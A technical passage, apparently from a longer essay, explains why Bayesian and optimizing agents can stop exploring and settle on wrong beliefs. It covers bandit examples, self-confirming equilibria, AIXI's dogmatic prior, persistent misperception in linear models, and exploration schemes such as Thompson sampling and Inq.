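Trying the risky arm is better than playing safe only if the discount factor γ exceeds 0.4/0.45, or 8/9. At γ = 0.8, trying it is worth 0.46, less than the safe arm's 0.5, so the agent plays safe. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 whichever hypothesis is true, so the agent's belief that the risky arm is good stays at 0.1. It faces the same choice at every step and never tries the risky arm. If that arm is good, the agent misses half the available reward forever, even though it predicts its own rewards exactly. At γ = 0.95, trying the risky arm is worth 0.5275, so the agent tries it once and learns whether it is good.

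The agent tries the arm if its belief that the arm is good exceeds 0.5(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.5γ), where γ is the discount factor. This threshold falls as the agent becomes more patient, from about 0.167 at γ = 0.8 to 0.048 at γ = 0.95 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.99. It stays above zero for any fixed γ below 1, so an agent with a sufficiently pessimistic prior never tries the arm.

The same comparison works for any risky arm. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2019) defines the Gittins index of a risky arm as the lowest payoff rate of the safe arm at which it is optimal to play safe forever. In the example, the index is 0.1/(1 − 0.9γ), which is 0.36 at γ = 0.8 and 0.69 at γ = 0.95. Both are well above the arm's expected reward of 0.1, and the difference is the most immediate expected reward the agent would give up to learn about the arm. A Bayes-optimal agent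 explores, but only while it expects the information to make up for the reward it gives up.

Competition can reduce exploration further. Brânzei and Peres study two players who each want to earn more than the other, and who see each other's choices but not each other's rewards. They prove that such players explore less than a single player would. Suppose Alice and Bob face the example at γ = 0.95, where a single player would try the risky arm. If Alice tries it and it is good, she leads by 0.5 for only two rounds, because Bob sees her stay with it and copies her. Her expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.10, while her expected loss from a bad arm is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so neither player tries it.

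### Noisy arms and bad luck

When rewards are noisy, an agent may try the better arm, have bad luck and give up on it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied this problem for a seller who does not know the demand for a product. The seller chooses among a few prices, and at each price a customer buys with some unknown probability. Rothschild showed that even a seller who experiments optimally may never learn which price is best, and with positive probability will settle on a worse one forever. (A seller who can vary the price continuously faces a different problem.)

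For example, suppose the risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, like the lamp's right button. The safe arm still pays 0.5, and the agent starts with even odds that the risky arm is good. As before, each play of the risky arm shifts those odds by a factor of four.

With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to continue at a belief of 0.2, even though the next play has an expected reward of only 0.32, and to quit at the next lower belief, 1/17. The agent therefore quits as soon as failures outnumber successes by two. If the arm is good, the chance that this ever happens is (0.2/0.8)², or 1/16. After quitting, the agent plays safe forever and loses an average of 0.3 per step.

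With γ = 0.99, the agent abandons an arm once failures outnumber successes by three, and it abandons a good arm with probability 1/64. With γ = 0.999, it waits until they outnumber successes by five, and the probability falls to 1/1024. The risk shrinks as the agent becomes more patient, but it never reaches zero.

When the agent quits, it believes the arm has a 1/17 chance of being good. Over many such problems drawn from its prior, one in 17 of the arms it abandons would be good, so someone who checked only whether its stated probabilities match observed frequencies would find nothing wrong.

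Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, call this outcome incomplete learning. The data are "endogenous" because the agent's own choices produce them. A seller may learn even less from a buyer who also thinks ahead, because a buyer who expects future prices to depend on today's decision may refuse a good offer to seem less keen. In the model of *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the seller then often does best to set prices that reveal nothing useful, and may even start below the lowest value the buyer could place on the product.

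### Beliefs that observations never contradict

The agent that never tries the risky arm is in a stable state. Its policy is the best one under its belief, and its belief assigns the right probability to everything it will observe while following that policy, so no observation gives the agent a reason to change either. Kalai and Lehrer called such a state a subjective equilibrium. With several agents, both conditions must hold for each agent in its own subjective environment.

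Bayesian learning leads towards these states because a Bayes-optimal agent meets the first condition at every step by definition, and merging brings it steadily closer to meeting the second. Neither condition requires the agent's off-path predictions to be true.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced a closely related concept, self-confirming equilibrium, in 1993. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the other players' strategies. These beliefs are correct for every situation that arises in play, but may be wrong about what the others would do in situations that don't arise. Subjective equilibrium also allows for mistakes about the rules of the game or anything else in the environment.

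Suppose the owners of two petrol stations each charge a high price and earn 10 a week. Each believes that cutting their price would start a price war that left both with 4. In fact, the other owner wouldn't react, and the one who cut their price would earn 13. Each expects to earn 10 at the high price and does, so neither discovers the mistake. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because either owner could earn more by cutting their price.

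From the outside, the two stations look just like stations that really would retaliate, for which the high price could be a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result concerns observable play, so it does not imply that the players are right about what would happen if they acted differently.

### The dogmatic prior

In the bandit example, the agent avoids the risky arm because it is impatient and pessimistic. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a prior that can keep an agent following almost any policy, however patient the agent is. The paper applies this prior to AIXI, the idealized agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives each computable environment a prior weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior.

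The construction starts with an ordinary mixture ξ over these environments, a computable policy π and a small number ε, such as 0.01. The policy can be bad, as long as it earns some reward.

A new hypothesis, D, gives every observation the same probability as ξ does as long as the agent acts as π prescribes. If the agent ever takes a different action, under D it receives a reward of 0 at that step and at every later one. A program that can run π and approximate ξ can also approximate D. Leike and Hutter include environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, so D already belongs to AIXI's class of hypotheses.

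The last step is to shift most of the prior weight to D:

ξ′ = (1 − ε) · D + ε · ξ

(These weights come from Leike's later version of the proof, which also works for narrower classes because it makes a separate copy of each environment.) The new prior still gives every environment at least ε times its old weight, so it rules none of them out.

Consider an agent with this prior that has followed π so far. On its history h, D and ξ have given identical probabilities to every observation. The posterior odds between them are therefore

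(1 − ε)/ε × L(h; D)/L(h; ξ) = (1 − ε)/ε

or 99 to 1 when ε is 0.01, after any number of steps. Learning still takes place within ξ, as good hypotheses gain weight and bad ones lose it. But D is defined by the forecasts of ξ, so its forecasts improve at exactly the same rate. Evidence that favors ξ over D could come only from an action that π does not prescribe. If the agent took one, a single positive reward would refute D completely.

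Whether the agent ever takes such an action depends on what it expects to gain. Under D, departing from π earns nothing. Under ξ, it earns at most 1. The agent therefore values any departure at no more than

(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1 = ε

So if the agent expects π to earn more than 0.01, it stays with π. It might earn 0.05 per step and never find out that another policy would earn 1. Patience does not help, because D predicts a permanent loss and the bound is the same for every discount factor. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior.

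The dogmatic prior does little harm to the agent's predictions, even though it can completely determine how the agent behaves. While the agent follows π, its forecasts are identical to those of the ordinary mixture. Under any other policy, the reduced weights add at most ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, to the bound on its total expected error.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which AIXI predicts a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If the policy π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI's success rate at one third, although random guessing would achieve one half. In a bandit problem, such a prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive expected reward.

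A prior can also remove any reason to prefer one action to another. Suppose the agent cares only about its first m steps. Leike and Hutter add a random key of m bits to each environment, and each bit determines whether the agent's two actions swap effects at one of those steps. If all keys are equally likely, every sequence of actions has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal under this prior.

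These results also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior like AIXI's. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. But a version of AIXI with a different prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the same test. An agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the test uses a suitable prior.

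### Why AIXI stops exploring

The dogmatic prior is an extreme choice, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal under any prior that gives every computable environment positive weight. In some of these environments, the value of its policy never approaches the best achievable value. Leike's version of the proof uses AIXI's success at predicting its own rewards to show that it must stop exploring.

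In an example environment μ, the agent has two actions. One pays 0.5 each time. The other starts a detour that gives no reward and then returns the agent to where it began. A detour that starts at step t lasts until the steps beyond it carry at most a fraction 1/t of the agent's total discount weight, so later detours are longer. With γ = 0.95, a detour takes 90 steps if it starts at step 100 and 135 if it starts at step 1,000.

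Suppose AIXI, acting in μ, took such detours infinitely often. At the start of a late detour, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which is close to zero. AIXI's estimate must then also be close to zero, by on-policy value convergence.

But AIXI always gives μ at least its prior weight w(μ), because μ is deterministic and AIXI observes what μ predicts. So AIXI always expects at least w(μ) × 0.5 from the action that gives reward 0.5, whatever it thinks of the other environments. This lower bound is fixed and positive, so the estimated value of the best policy cannot approach zero. AIXI therefore takes the detour only finitely many times.

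Let t₀ be a time after which AIXI never takes the detour again, and consider a second environment that matches μ until t₀. After t₀, the action that used to start the detour leads to a reward of 1 forever, while the other action still gives 0.5. This environment is also computable. AIXI receives the same observations in it as in μ, so it behaves the same way and gets 0.5 per step when it could get 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", in which the agent eventually considers its current strategy good enough that further exploration is not worthwhile.

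The proof holds for any positive weight w(μ) and any fixed discount factor below 1. A different prior changes when the agent stops exploring and which environments it then fails in, but the agent still fails in some environment in the class. In 2005, Hutter wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is instead a "relative theory of intelligence", because its behavior depends on its prior.

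One can defend AIXI's decision not to explore as correct under its prior, which implies that exploring would probably lose more reward than it gained. But this defence depends on the prior being sound, and the agent may never collect the evidence that would show the prior to be wrong.

### Whether a more reasonable prior would help

One could object that a 99 per cent weight on a hypothesis like D is unrealistic, and a more moderate prior does limit the damage. Suppose an agent gives D a weight of 10 per cent and its current policy earns 0.5. The agent values a new policy that would earn v under the ordinary mixture at 0.9v, so it switches if v exceeds about 0.56. A new policy must still look better than the current one by some margin, but the agent no longer keeps its current policy almost regardless of how little that policy earns.

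It is harder to say in general which priors are reasonable. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine). For passive prediction of a computable sequence, this choice changes the bound on the number of wrong guesses only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no comparable guarantee holds for AIXI's behaviour.

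They agree that the languages behind their bad priors are unnatural, but a test based on program length does not easily exclude them. Such a test could accept a language only if short programs translate between it and some reference language. With ε = 0.01, however, an ordinary program needs only seven extra bits in the dogmatic language, and translation in the other direction is also short if the policy π is simple. The test also requires choosing a reference language, which raises the same problem again. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by looking for a stable distribution over languages, based on how easily each can simulate the others, but found that none exists.

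Even a standard prior can lead to too little exploration. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies two arms that give a reward of 0 or 1 with unknown probabilities. The prior for each arm is a Beta distribution, which gives weight to every range of success rates. Agents arrive one after another, see all earlier results and each control a fixed number of consecutive plays. Each agent chooses the best policy for its own plays, so it has some reason to explore. The model also describes one person who uses a service in short bursts and plans only to the end of each burst.

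Banihashem and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, the agents give up on the better arm after a limited number of tries, so the expected total loss grows in proportion to time. This holds for any fixed episode length, and whether agents aim to maximize their total reward, their best result or their worst. The result depends on noise. If the payoffs were deterministic and each agent aimed only to maximize its best result, the first agent would try both arms and show all later agents which one is better.

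Restricting the set of environments helps more, provided that the restriction is true. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent eventually gets from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows, so no action can lead to permanent punishment. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent whose hypotheses are all finite processes of this kind is asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon grows without limit. The reward lost by exploring everything again then shrinks toward zero as a share of the reward within the horizon. This argument fails with a fixed discount factor. The bandit in the earlier example is an ergodic process with only one state, but at γ = 0.8 the agent never tries the good arm.

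A prior can also link the actions an agent takes to those it does not. Suppose the agent at the lamp is certain that both buttons work equally well. It then treats each press of the left button as evidence about the right one, so it can learn the right button's success rate without ever pressing that button. But if the buttons differ, the agent will become confident of a wrong rate for the right button, and pressing the left one will never correct the error.

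## Learning a response curve while choosing the input

Rothschild's seller had only a few prices to choose from and could learn nothing about one price from sales at another. A seller who can charge any price, and who knows that demand follows a straight line, seems much better off. With enough data, this seller can work out the whole line from sales at two different prices, however close together they are. If the seller bases the price on its latest estimate of demand, the price will keep moving a little as the estimate changes.

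Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, show that such a seller still generally fails to learn the line. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses an input x from an interval and observes an outcome

y = α + βx + ε

where ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent knows all this except the intercept α and the slope β. Its prior is a normal distribution over the two, which gives positive probability to every neighborhood of every line. As with the coin of unknown bias, no single line has positive weight, so the error bound ln(1/w) does not apply.

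### False lines that fit the data

In the papers' main example, a firm shifts its advertising effort by x from a neutral level, observes sales y and earns y − x²/2. Suppose the firm is myopic, meaning it cares only about the current payoff. If it estimates the intercept as a and the slope as b, it expects to earn a + bx − x²/2, which is highest at x = b.

If the true values are α = β = 10, the best input is 10, which yields average sales of 110 and a payoff of 60. If the firm instead believes that a = 26 and b = 8, it chooses x = 8 and predicts sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. True average sales at that input are also 10 + 10 × 8 = 90, so the believed and true lines cross there and the firm's prediction is right. But the firm earns 90 − 32 = 58, when it could earn 60.

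Many other false beliefs have the same property. In this example, they are all the beliefs with a = 10 + 10b − b² and a slope b within the permitted range of inputs.

| Believed intercept a | Believed slope b | Input chosen | Average sales, predicted and actual | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6 | 6 | 70 | 52 |
| 26 | 8 | 8 | 90 | 58 |
| 10 (true) | 10 (true) | 10 | 110 | 60 |
| −14 | 12 | 12 | 130 | 58 |

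Each row is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. It consists of an action that is optimal given the agent's belief, and a belief that gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the data the action produces. The best-fitting hypotheses are those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted outcome distributions. The definition also covers agents whose hypotheses are all false. Here the true line is among the hypotheses, so the best fit is exact, a + bx = α + βx, and the equilibrium is a single-agent subjective equilibrium.

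The existence of these equilibria does not show that a learner ends up in one. *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning* (Kiefer and Nyarko, 1989) proved that beliefs and actions converge in problems of this kind. According to Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation*, it also showed that an agent learns the true line if its input never settles, and otherwise learns at least the average outcome at the input it settles on. Beliefs can therefore converge to a false limit, as *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) had shown for a wider class of problems. These results do not determine how likely a false limit is.

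In 1976, Anderson and Taylor ran simulations in which an agent that repeatedly estimated a line and acted on the estimate found the true values. In 1982, Lai and Robbins disproved the conjecture that this always happens, with an example in which the inputs get stuck at the edge of the permitted range. Keskin and Zeevi (2017) recount this history in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* and prove that, in a model with only one unknown parameter, the inputs can also get stuck inside the range with positive probability.

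### Why the information runs out

The firm's uncertainty about the slope depends on how much its inputs have varied. Let V be the slope precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the firm's belief about the slope. Let A be the number of observations so far, with the prior counted as some number of extra observations, and let x̄ be the average input over all of them. Bayes' rule then gives

new V = V + A/(A + 1) · (x − x̄)²

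Suppose A is 100 and the average input is 8. Choosing 8 again adds nothing to V, choosing 8.1 adds about 0.01, and choosing 10 adds about 4. The formula does not include sales, so anyone assessing such a learner can calculate V from its prior and past inputs alone. Kaji and colleagues prove that, apart from events of probability zero, the agent learns the true line if and only if V grows without limit.

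The gap between the new input and the average also determines how far the slope estimate moves:

change in b = A/(A + 1) · (x − x̄)/(new V) · (observed y − predicted y)

If V is 10 and sales exceed the prediction by 2, a gap of 0.1 raises the estimate by 0.02, while a gap of 2 raises it by 0.28. The firm's next input equals its new estimate. So a small gap leads to a small revision, which leads to a small change in the input and to little new information. Once the sample is large and V is high, the gap D follows approximately

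next D ≈ (1 + ε/V) · D

The gap typically shrinks even though the multiplier in brackets averages 1, because a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original. The average logarithm of the multiplier is negative, at about −1/(2V²). If V stays near 10, the gap typically shrinks by half a per cent per step and falls below 1 per cent of its original size after a thousand steps.

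Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, had already described this mechanism, which they call a "stochastic ratchet effect", for an agent choosing among finitely many hypotheses. The linear model adds a complication because the effect weakens as V rises. At V = 100 the gap shrinks by only 0.005 per cent per step. Most of Kaji and colleagues' proof is devoted to showing that the small remaining variation does not add up to unlimited information, as it could if the gap shrank too slowly.

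### When the agent fails to learn

The result holds for any smooth rule that turns beliefs into inputs, whether or not the rule maximizes anything. "Smooth" means here that, when the agent is nearly certain, small changes in its belief cause small and steadily varying changes in its input. Let h(a, b) be the input the agent would choose if it were certain of a and b, and let h_a and h_b be the rates at which this input changes with a and b. The other requirement is the transversality condition:

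h_b ≠ h · h_a

Data at the current input x cannot distinguish between beliefs that make the same prediction there. If the slope estimate rises by a small amount s, the intercept estimate must fall by x · s to keep the prediction at x the same. This changes the chosen input by (h_b − h · h_a) · s. Transversality therefore requires the agent's input to respond to belief changes that leave its current prediction unchanged. The advertiser meets this condition because h = b, so h_b = 1 and h_a = 0. If its belief moves from (26, 8) to (18, 9), it still predicts sales of 90 at an input of 8, but it raises its input to 9.

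An agent that responds to its beliefs learns less because its response makes the multiplier random, and that randomness shrinks the gap.

Kaji and colleagues prove that, under the agent's prior, complete learning has probability zero on the set of lines where both conditions hold. For almost every true line in that set, the slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability one. The same is true where the agent ends up at a limit such as a spending cap, because its data then come from a single input. For the advertiser, these results cover every true slope except those exactly equal to the lowest or highest permitted input. Some smooth rules violate transversality on a substantial set of lines, but an arbitrarily small change to such a rule makes it satisfy the condition almost everywhere.

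The result also covers the seller, apart from some borderline cases. Suppose true demand is 1 − x at price x, and production costs nothing. A seller who believes demand is 1.2 − 1.5x charges 0.4 and sells 0.6 units, as predicted. The seller earns 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 available at the best price of 0.5.

An agent that understands the theorem knows in advance that its slope estimate will end up at least slightly wrong. Its belief about the slope never becomes certain, but settles on a normal distribution with variance 1/V, where V is now the final slope precision. If the true line is drawn from the agent's prior, this distribution correctly describes the remaining error. An advertiser with a final V of 10 expects to lose 1/(2V), or 0.05 per period, because it doesn't know the exact slope. The loss from incomplete learning therefore depends on how high V gets before it stops growing.

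Large errors can also persist, even with unlimited data. Kaji and colleagues show that for any false equilibrium in the table, there are priors from which the belief stays close to that equilibrium forever, with probability as close to one as desired. Such a prior must already be concentrated near the false line, but it does not rule out the true one. Economists had previously obtained similar equilibria by assuming that the agent never revises a false belief about its own ability.

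Sizeable errors can arise without concentrated priors, however. Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers with α = β = 10 and inputs between 0 and 20. All had the same weak prior, whose best guess was the true line, and they differed only in the noise they observed. After 5,000 periods, their estimates lay very close to the curve of equilibria, and the precision of their slope estimates had almost stopped growing. The estimated intercept was too low for 44 per cent of them and too high for 56 per cent. The paper calls the second group overconfident because they credited too much of their sales to their own baseline and too little to advertising.

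### Agents that value information

A myopic agent ignores what it could learn by varying its input. Some automated systems are myopic, such as bidding software built to maximize each period's payoff, but a patient firm might experiment. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that an agent that plans optimally also fails to learn, for every discount factor below one.

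A rough calculation for the advertiser shows why. Suppose its preferred input equals its average past input, and it considers a single experiment at a distance d from both. The experiment costs d²/2 now. It raises V by about d², which reduces the expected loss in each later period by at most d²/(2V²). With discount factor γ, these later gains are worth at most γ/(1 − γ) times that amount. The experiment can therefore pay for itself only if

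V² < γ/(1 − γ)

The distance d no longer appears, so a small experiment is no better value than a large one. The advertiser stops experimenting once V reaches about 4.4 at γ = 0.95, 9.9 at γ = 0.99 and 32 at γ = 0.999. A more patient advertiser learns more before stopping, but at any fixed γ it eventually stops.

The full proof is harder because an optimal policy need not be smooth. The best input may jump when beliefs change slightly, and several inputs may be equally good. Kaji and colleagues show that, near the beliefs that matter, every optimal input is still very close to a smooth rule. The difference is at most proportional to the square of the input gap plus the remaining uncertainty about the average outcome, which is too small to stop the gap from shrinking. Loertscher and McLennan had reached a similar conclusion, but only for small discount factors.

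It follows that, at the parameters the theorem covers, no policy with a positive chance of learning the line completely can be optimal. But such a policy may fall only slightly short of the optimum. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, showed that for any margin, however small, some policy within that margin of the optimum lets the agent learn every parameter that data can identify. Other policies within the same margin may behave very differently in the long run.

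Wieland's results are more favorable to optimal experimentation. In simulations of a similar linear problem, agents that did not experiment often developed long-lasting biases. Optimal experimenters very rarely did, and they also learned much faster and earned more. The two sets of results are compatible because Wieland looked for persistent biases that show up in simulated data, while the theorem counts any permanent error in the slope.

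The simulations in Part II show large errors, but for impatient agents. Kaji and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.6, at which a reward ten steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value, and ran 256 paths of 1,000 periods for each case. In the advertising example, the true slope was 1. Agents that started with an estimate of 0.5 ended at a median of 0.53, and those that started at 1.5 ended at 1.36. The true slope was only one standard deviation from the initial estimate, so their priors were not extreme. With another prior, some agents' estimates stayed near a wrong slope while other agents kept learning. Sellers facing a true slope of −1 ended at medians of −1.57 or −0.66, depending on their prior, and the results were similar for a central bank learning how its policy affects inflation. At such a low discount factor, the agents had little reason to experiment, so these figures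 do not indicate how large a patient agent's error would be.

The conclusion changes if only the long-run average payoff matters. An agent can then experiment forever without lowering that average, as long as the share of payoff it loses to experiments shrinks toward zero. Learning guarantees for methods such as Thompson sampling typically use a standard of this kind, so they do not conflict with the theorem.

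### Exceptions and limits

An agent that chooses x so that its predicted outcome a + bx equals a target can learn the line, even though transversality fails everywhere. Transversality fails because a belief change that leaves the prediction unchanged gives the agent no reason to change its input. The agent still adjusts its input to correct errors in its estimate of the average outcome. Those errors shrink roughly as 1/√t, so their squares shrink roughly as 1/t. Because the sum of these squares has no limit, V grows forever, though slowly.

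Kaji and colleagues prove this for an agent whose payoff is −y² and whose prior is centered on the line with intercept 0 and slope 1. If the prior has a variance of 0.001 for each parameter and the true line is drawn from it, the agent has a more than 96 per cent chance of learning completely. They also show that if the true line is exactly the one at the prior's center, the agent cannot get stuck at a false equilibrium with slope 2 the way the advertiser gets stuck at false equilibria.

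A small change to the objective can remove this exception. Suppose a central bank aims at an inflation target, but its objective also includes a small penalty for using its policy instrument. Transversality then holds for almost every true line, and the bank fails to learn, although the theorem again does not imply that its error is large.

The papers assume that all relevant data come from the agent's own choices. Mandated experiments, a competitor's actions or natural variation could each supply the missing information. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) examines when outside variation is enough in problems with finitely many actions. The agent fits a reward function to its data by least squares and always takes the action that looks best. A "decoy" is a false reward function whose best action is actually inferior but yields exactly the reward the function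 predicts. The advertiser's belief (26, 8) has the same structure. If a decoy exists, the agent has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of getting stuck with it forever. If there is none, the agent's total loss grows only logarithmically with time.

In some problems, each decision comes with a context, such as a customer's characteristics. If rewards are linear and the contexts are diverse enough, the agent succeeds without deliberately exploring, because the changing contexts lead it to vary its actions. It may still fail if the contexts vary along only a few dimensions. If the agent knows only that similar actions and contexts have similar rewards, it can get stuck in almost every problem.

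Some changes in the environment can also help. Keskin and Zeevi find that an agent acting on its current estimate can still get stuck if the unknown parameter only fluctuates, but it escapes if the parameter drifts away from the uninformative point faster than a critical rate. In a stable environment, the agent can avoid getting stuck by estimating from a suitably chosen window of recent data, because old observations then no longer keep the estimate from changing.

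Kaji and colleagues' theorems also rely on the linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, which lets a few numbers track the agent's belief. The feedback requires only that the agent's input follows its estimate and that its estimate moves less when its input varies less. It is not known whether the feedback always leaves the agent with too little information in more complicated models.

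## Adding exploration, and what it costs

The good enough effect, which stops AIXI from exploring, also arises with much simpler hypotheses. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The steady action always gives a reward of 0.5. The locked action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of one half to "forever", and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, a plan that tries the locked action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the expected value of another attempt is at most 0.455. The agent therefore stops trying, even though the action might start giving rewards at step 101.

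A designer can make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. The usual aim is asymptotic optimality, which several kinds of agent achieve.

### Versions of asymptotic optimality

The gap at step t is the value of the best policy for the true environment minus the value of the agent's policy, both calculated from the agent's current history. An agent is asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero as t grows, whichever environment on its list of hypotheses is the true one. Versions of asymptotic optimality differ in the kind of convergence they require.

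| Version | What must go to zero | Serious mistakes it still allows | Agent that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (almost sure) | The gap itself, with probability one | Only finitely many | Inq, if the planning horizon is bounded |
| In mean | The expected gap at step t | Infinitely many, if their probability vanishes | Thompson sampling |
| Weak (averaged over time) | The average gap over the first t steps, with probability one | Infinitely many, if their share of the time vanishes | BayesExp, if the horizon grows more slowly than t |

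The strong version implies the other two, but optimality in mean and weak optimality do not imply each other. No Bayes-optimal agent achieves any of them when every computable environment is possible, by the earlier argument about AIXI.

The agent must explore forever because an action that has brought no reward so far may bring one later. Trying the action once may not be enough, since the reward may come only after many steps without one. Each exploration therefore has to last for an effective horizon, the number of steps that carry all but a small share ε of the remaining discount weight. With a fixed discount factor, this number never changes. But if step t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)) and ε is 1 per cent, the horizon at step t is 99t, so an exploration that starts at step 1,000 lasts 99,000 steps.

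Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments if the discounting is computable. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. If a policy keeps choosing "down" for long enough to use up a quarter of its remaining discount weight, its value at the start of that run is at most 0.375. The optimal value is 0.5, so a strongly optimal policy can make only finitely many such runs. But a policy that makes no such runs after some step fails in another environment, which is the same except that a later run of that length unlocks a reward of 1 forever.

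An agent can avoid this dilemma by randomizing. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores infinitely often, yet its chance of exploring goes to zero as t grows.

Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in this class, because an environment can run the policy as a subroutine and give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. No program can therefore implement the agents in the table when every computable environment is possible, although programs can implement them for smaller classes.

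### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the method now named after him in 1933, for bandit problems. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied this version of it:

1. Draw one environment at random, giving each a probability equal to its current posterior weight.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
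3. Update the posterior on everything observed, and draw again.

The share ε that defines the horizon shrinks over time, so the agent gradually takes more of the future into account.

A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.8 never tries the earlier risky arm, which has a 10 per cent chance of being good. A Thompson sampler draws the optimistic hypothesis about once in ten draws, so it has a 99 per cent chance of trying the arm by the 44th draw. If the arm is bad, the sampler still stays with it for a whole horizon, which is 21 steps when ε is 1 per cent. It loses 10.5 in reward over those steps, although it could have learned that the arm is bad from one try, losing 0.5.

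Leike explains informally why the method works. If the agent draws a hypothesis that overestimates the available reward, it earns less than predicted, and the hypothesis loses weight. A hypothesis that underestimates the available reward may still correctly predict the reward from its own best policy, so following that policy may give the agent no evidence against it. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent continues to draw good hypotheses. When it acts on those, it earns more than the pessimistic hypothesis predicts, and the pessimistic hypothesis loses weight.

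This argument is hard to turn into a proof because noise can make a good policy do badly. Leike and colleagues' proof starts from on-path merging. In the long run, the hypotheses that keep their weight must agree in their predictions about what the agent's own behavior will produce. The agent behaves by drawing one of these hypotheses at random, according to weight, and following its best policy. Suppose hypothesis ρ keeps a weight of at least 0.1. From any step, the agent then has at least a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of following ρ's best policy for a full horizon, since it may need to draw ρ twice in a row. If the hypotheses' predictions differed by d under that policy, they would differ by at least 0.01d under the agent's own behavior. The difference under the agent's own behavior goes to zero, so d must too.

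Write π(μ) and π(ρ) for the best policies in the true environment and in ρ. The agreement leads to

V(π(μ); μ) ≈ V(π(μ); ρ) ≤ V(π(ρ); ρ) ≈ V(π(ρ); μ)

The inequality holds because π(ρ) is the best policy in ρ. So π(ρ), the policy the agent follows, earns nearly as much in the true environment as the best policy there.

The proof requires a countable list of environments in which the true one has positive weight. It does not cover smooth priors like the advertiser's, and it gives no rate of convergence.

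Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to each hypothesis it draws. Leike and colleagues describe a side path that never gives reward in the true environment but might open later under other hypotheses, so the agent must keep checking it. After the first step of each check, turning back would be best, but the agent goes on because it has committed to the hypothesis it drew. At γ = 0.9, going on reduces value by 0.045, and this happens infinitely often.

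The extra exploration can also fail to justify the reward it loses. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0.995 and exactly one of 100 others gives 1, while the rest give nothing. At γ = 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent always chooses the first arm. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 useless arms on average before it finds the best one. Even if it resamples after every step, it needs about 10,000 further steps to make up the loss.

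### Learning what no good policy requires

Thompson sampling does not always lead to complete learning, because the agent tests only policies that are best under some hypothesis. In the original lamp example, pressing left is optimal under both hypotheses. A Thompson sampler that breaks ties in favor of the left button will press it whichever hypothesis it draws, and so never learn about the right button.

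Tor Lattimore's BayesExp instead explores to gain information, measured as the expected change in its posterior. It normally acts like a Bayes-optimal agent, but when the expected information gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold, it spends one effective horizon following the policy with the highest expected gain. In the lamp example, pressing right at even odds has an expected gain of 0.19 nats, while pressing left has none.

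Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed that strong optimality is possible, which had been an open question, by introducing an "inquisitive" agent called Inq in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. At each step, Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length, including those it could have begun earlier. For each, it takes the expedition's next action with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a cap. If Inq's prior has finite entropy, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring goes to zero, as does the information that any expedition of a given length could still provide. Inq's forecasts over any fixed number of steps then become correct for every course of action, including those it does not intend to take.

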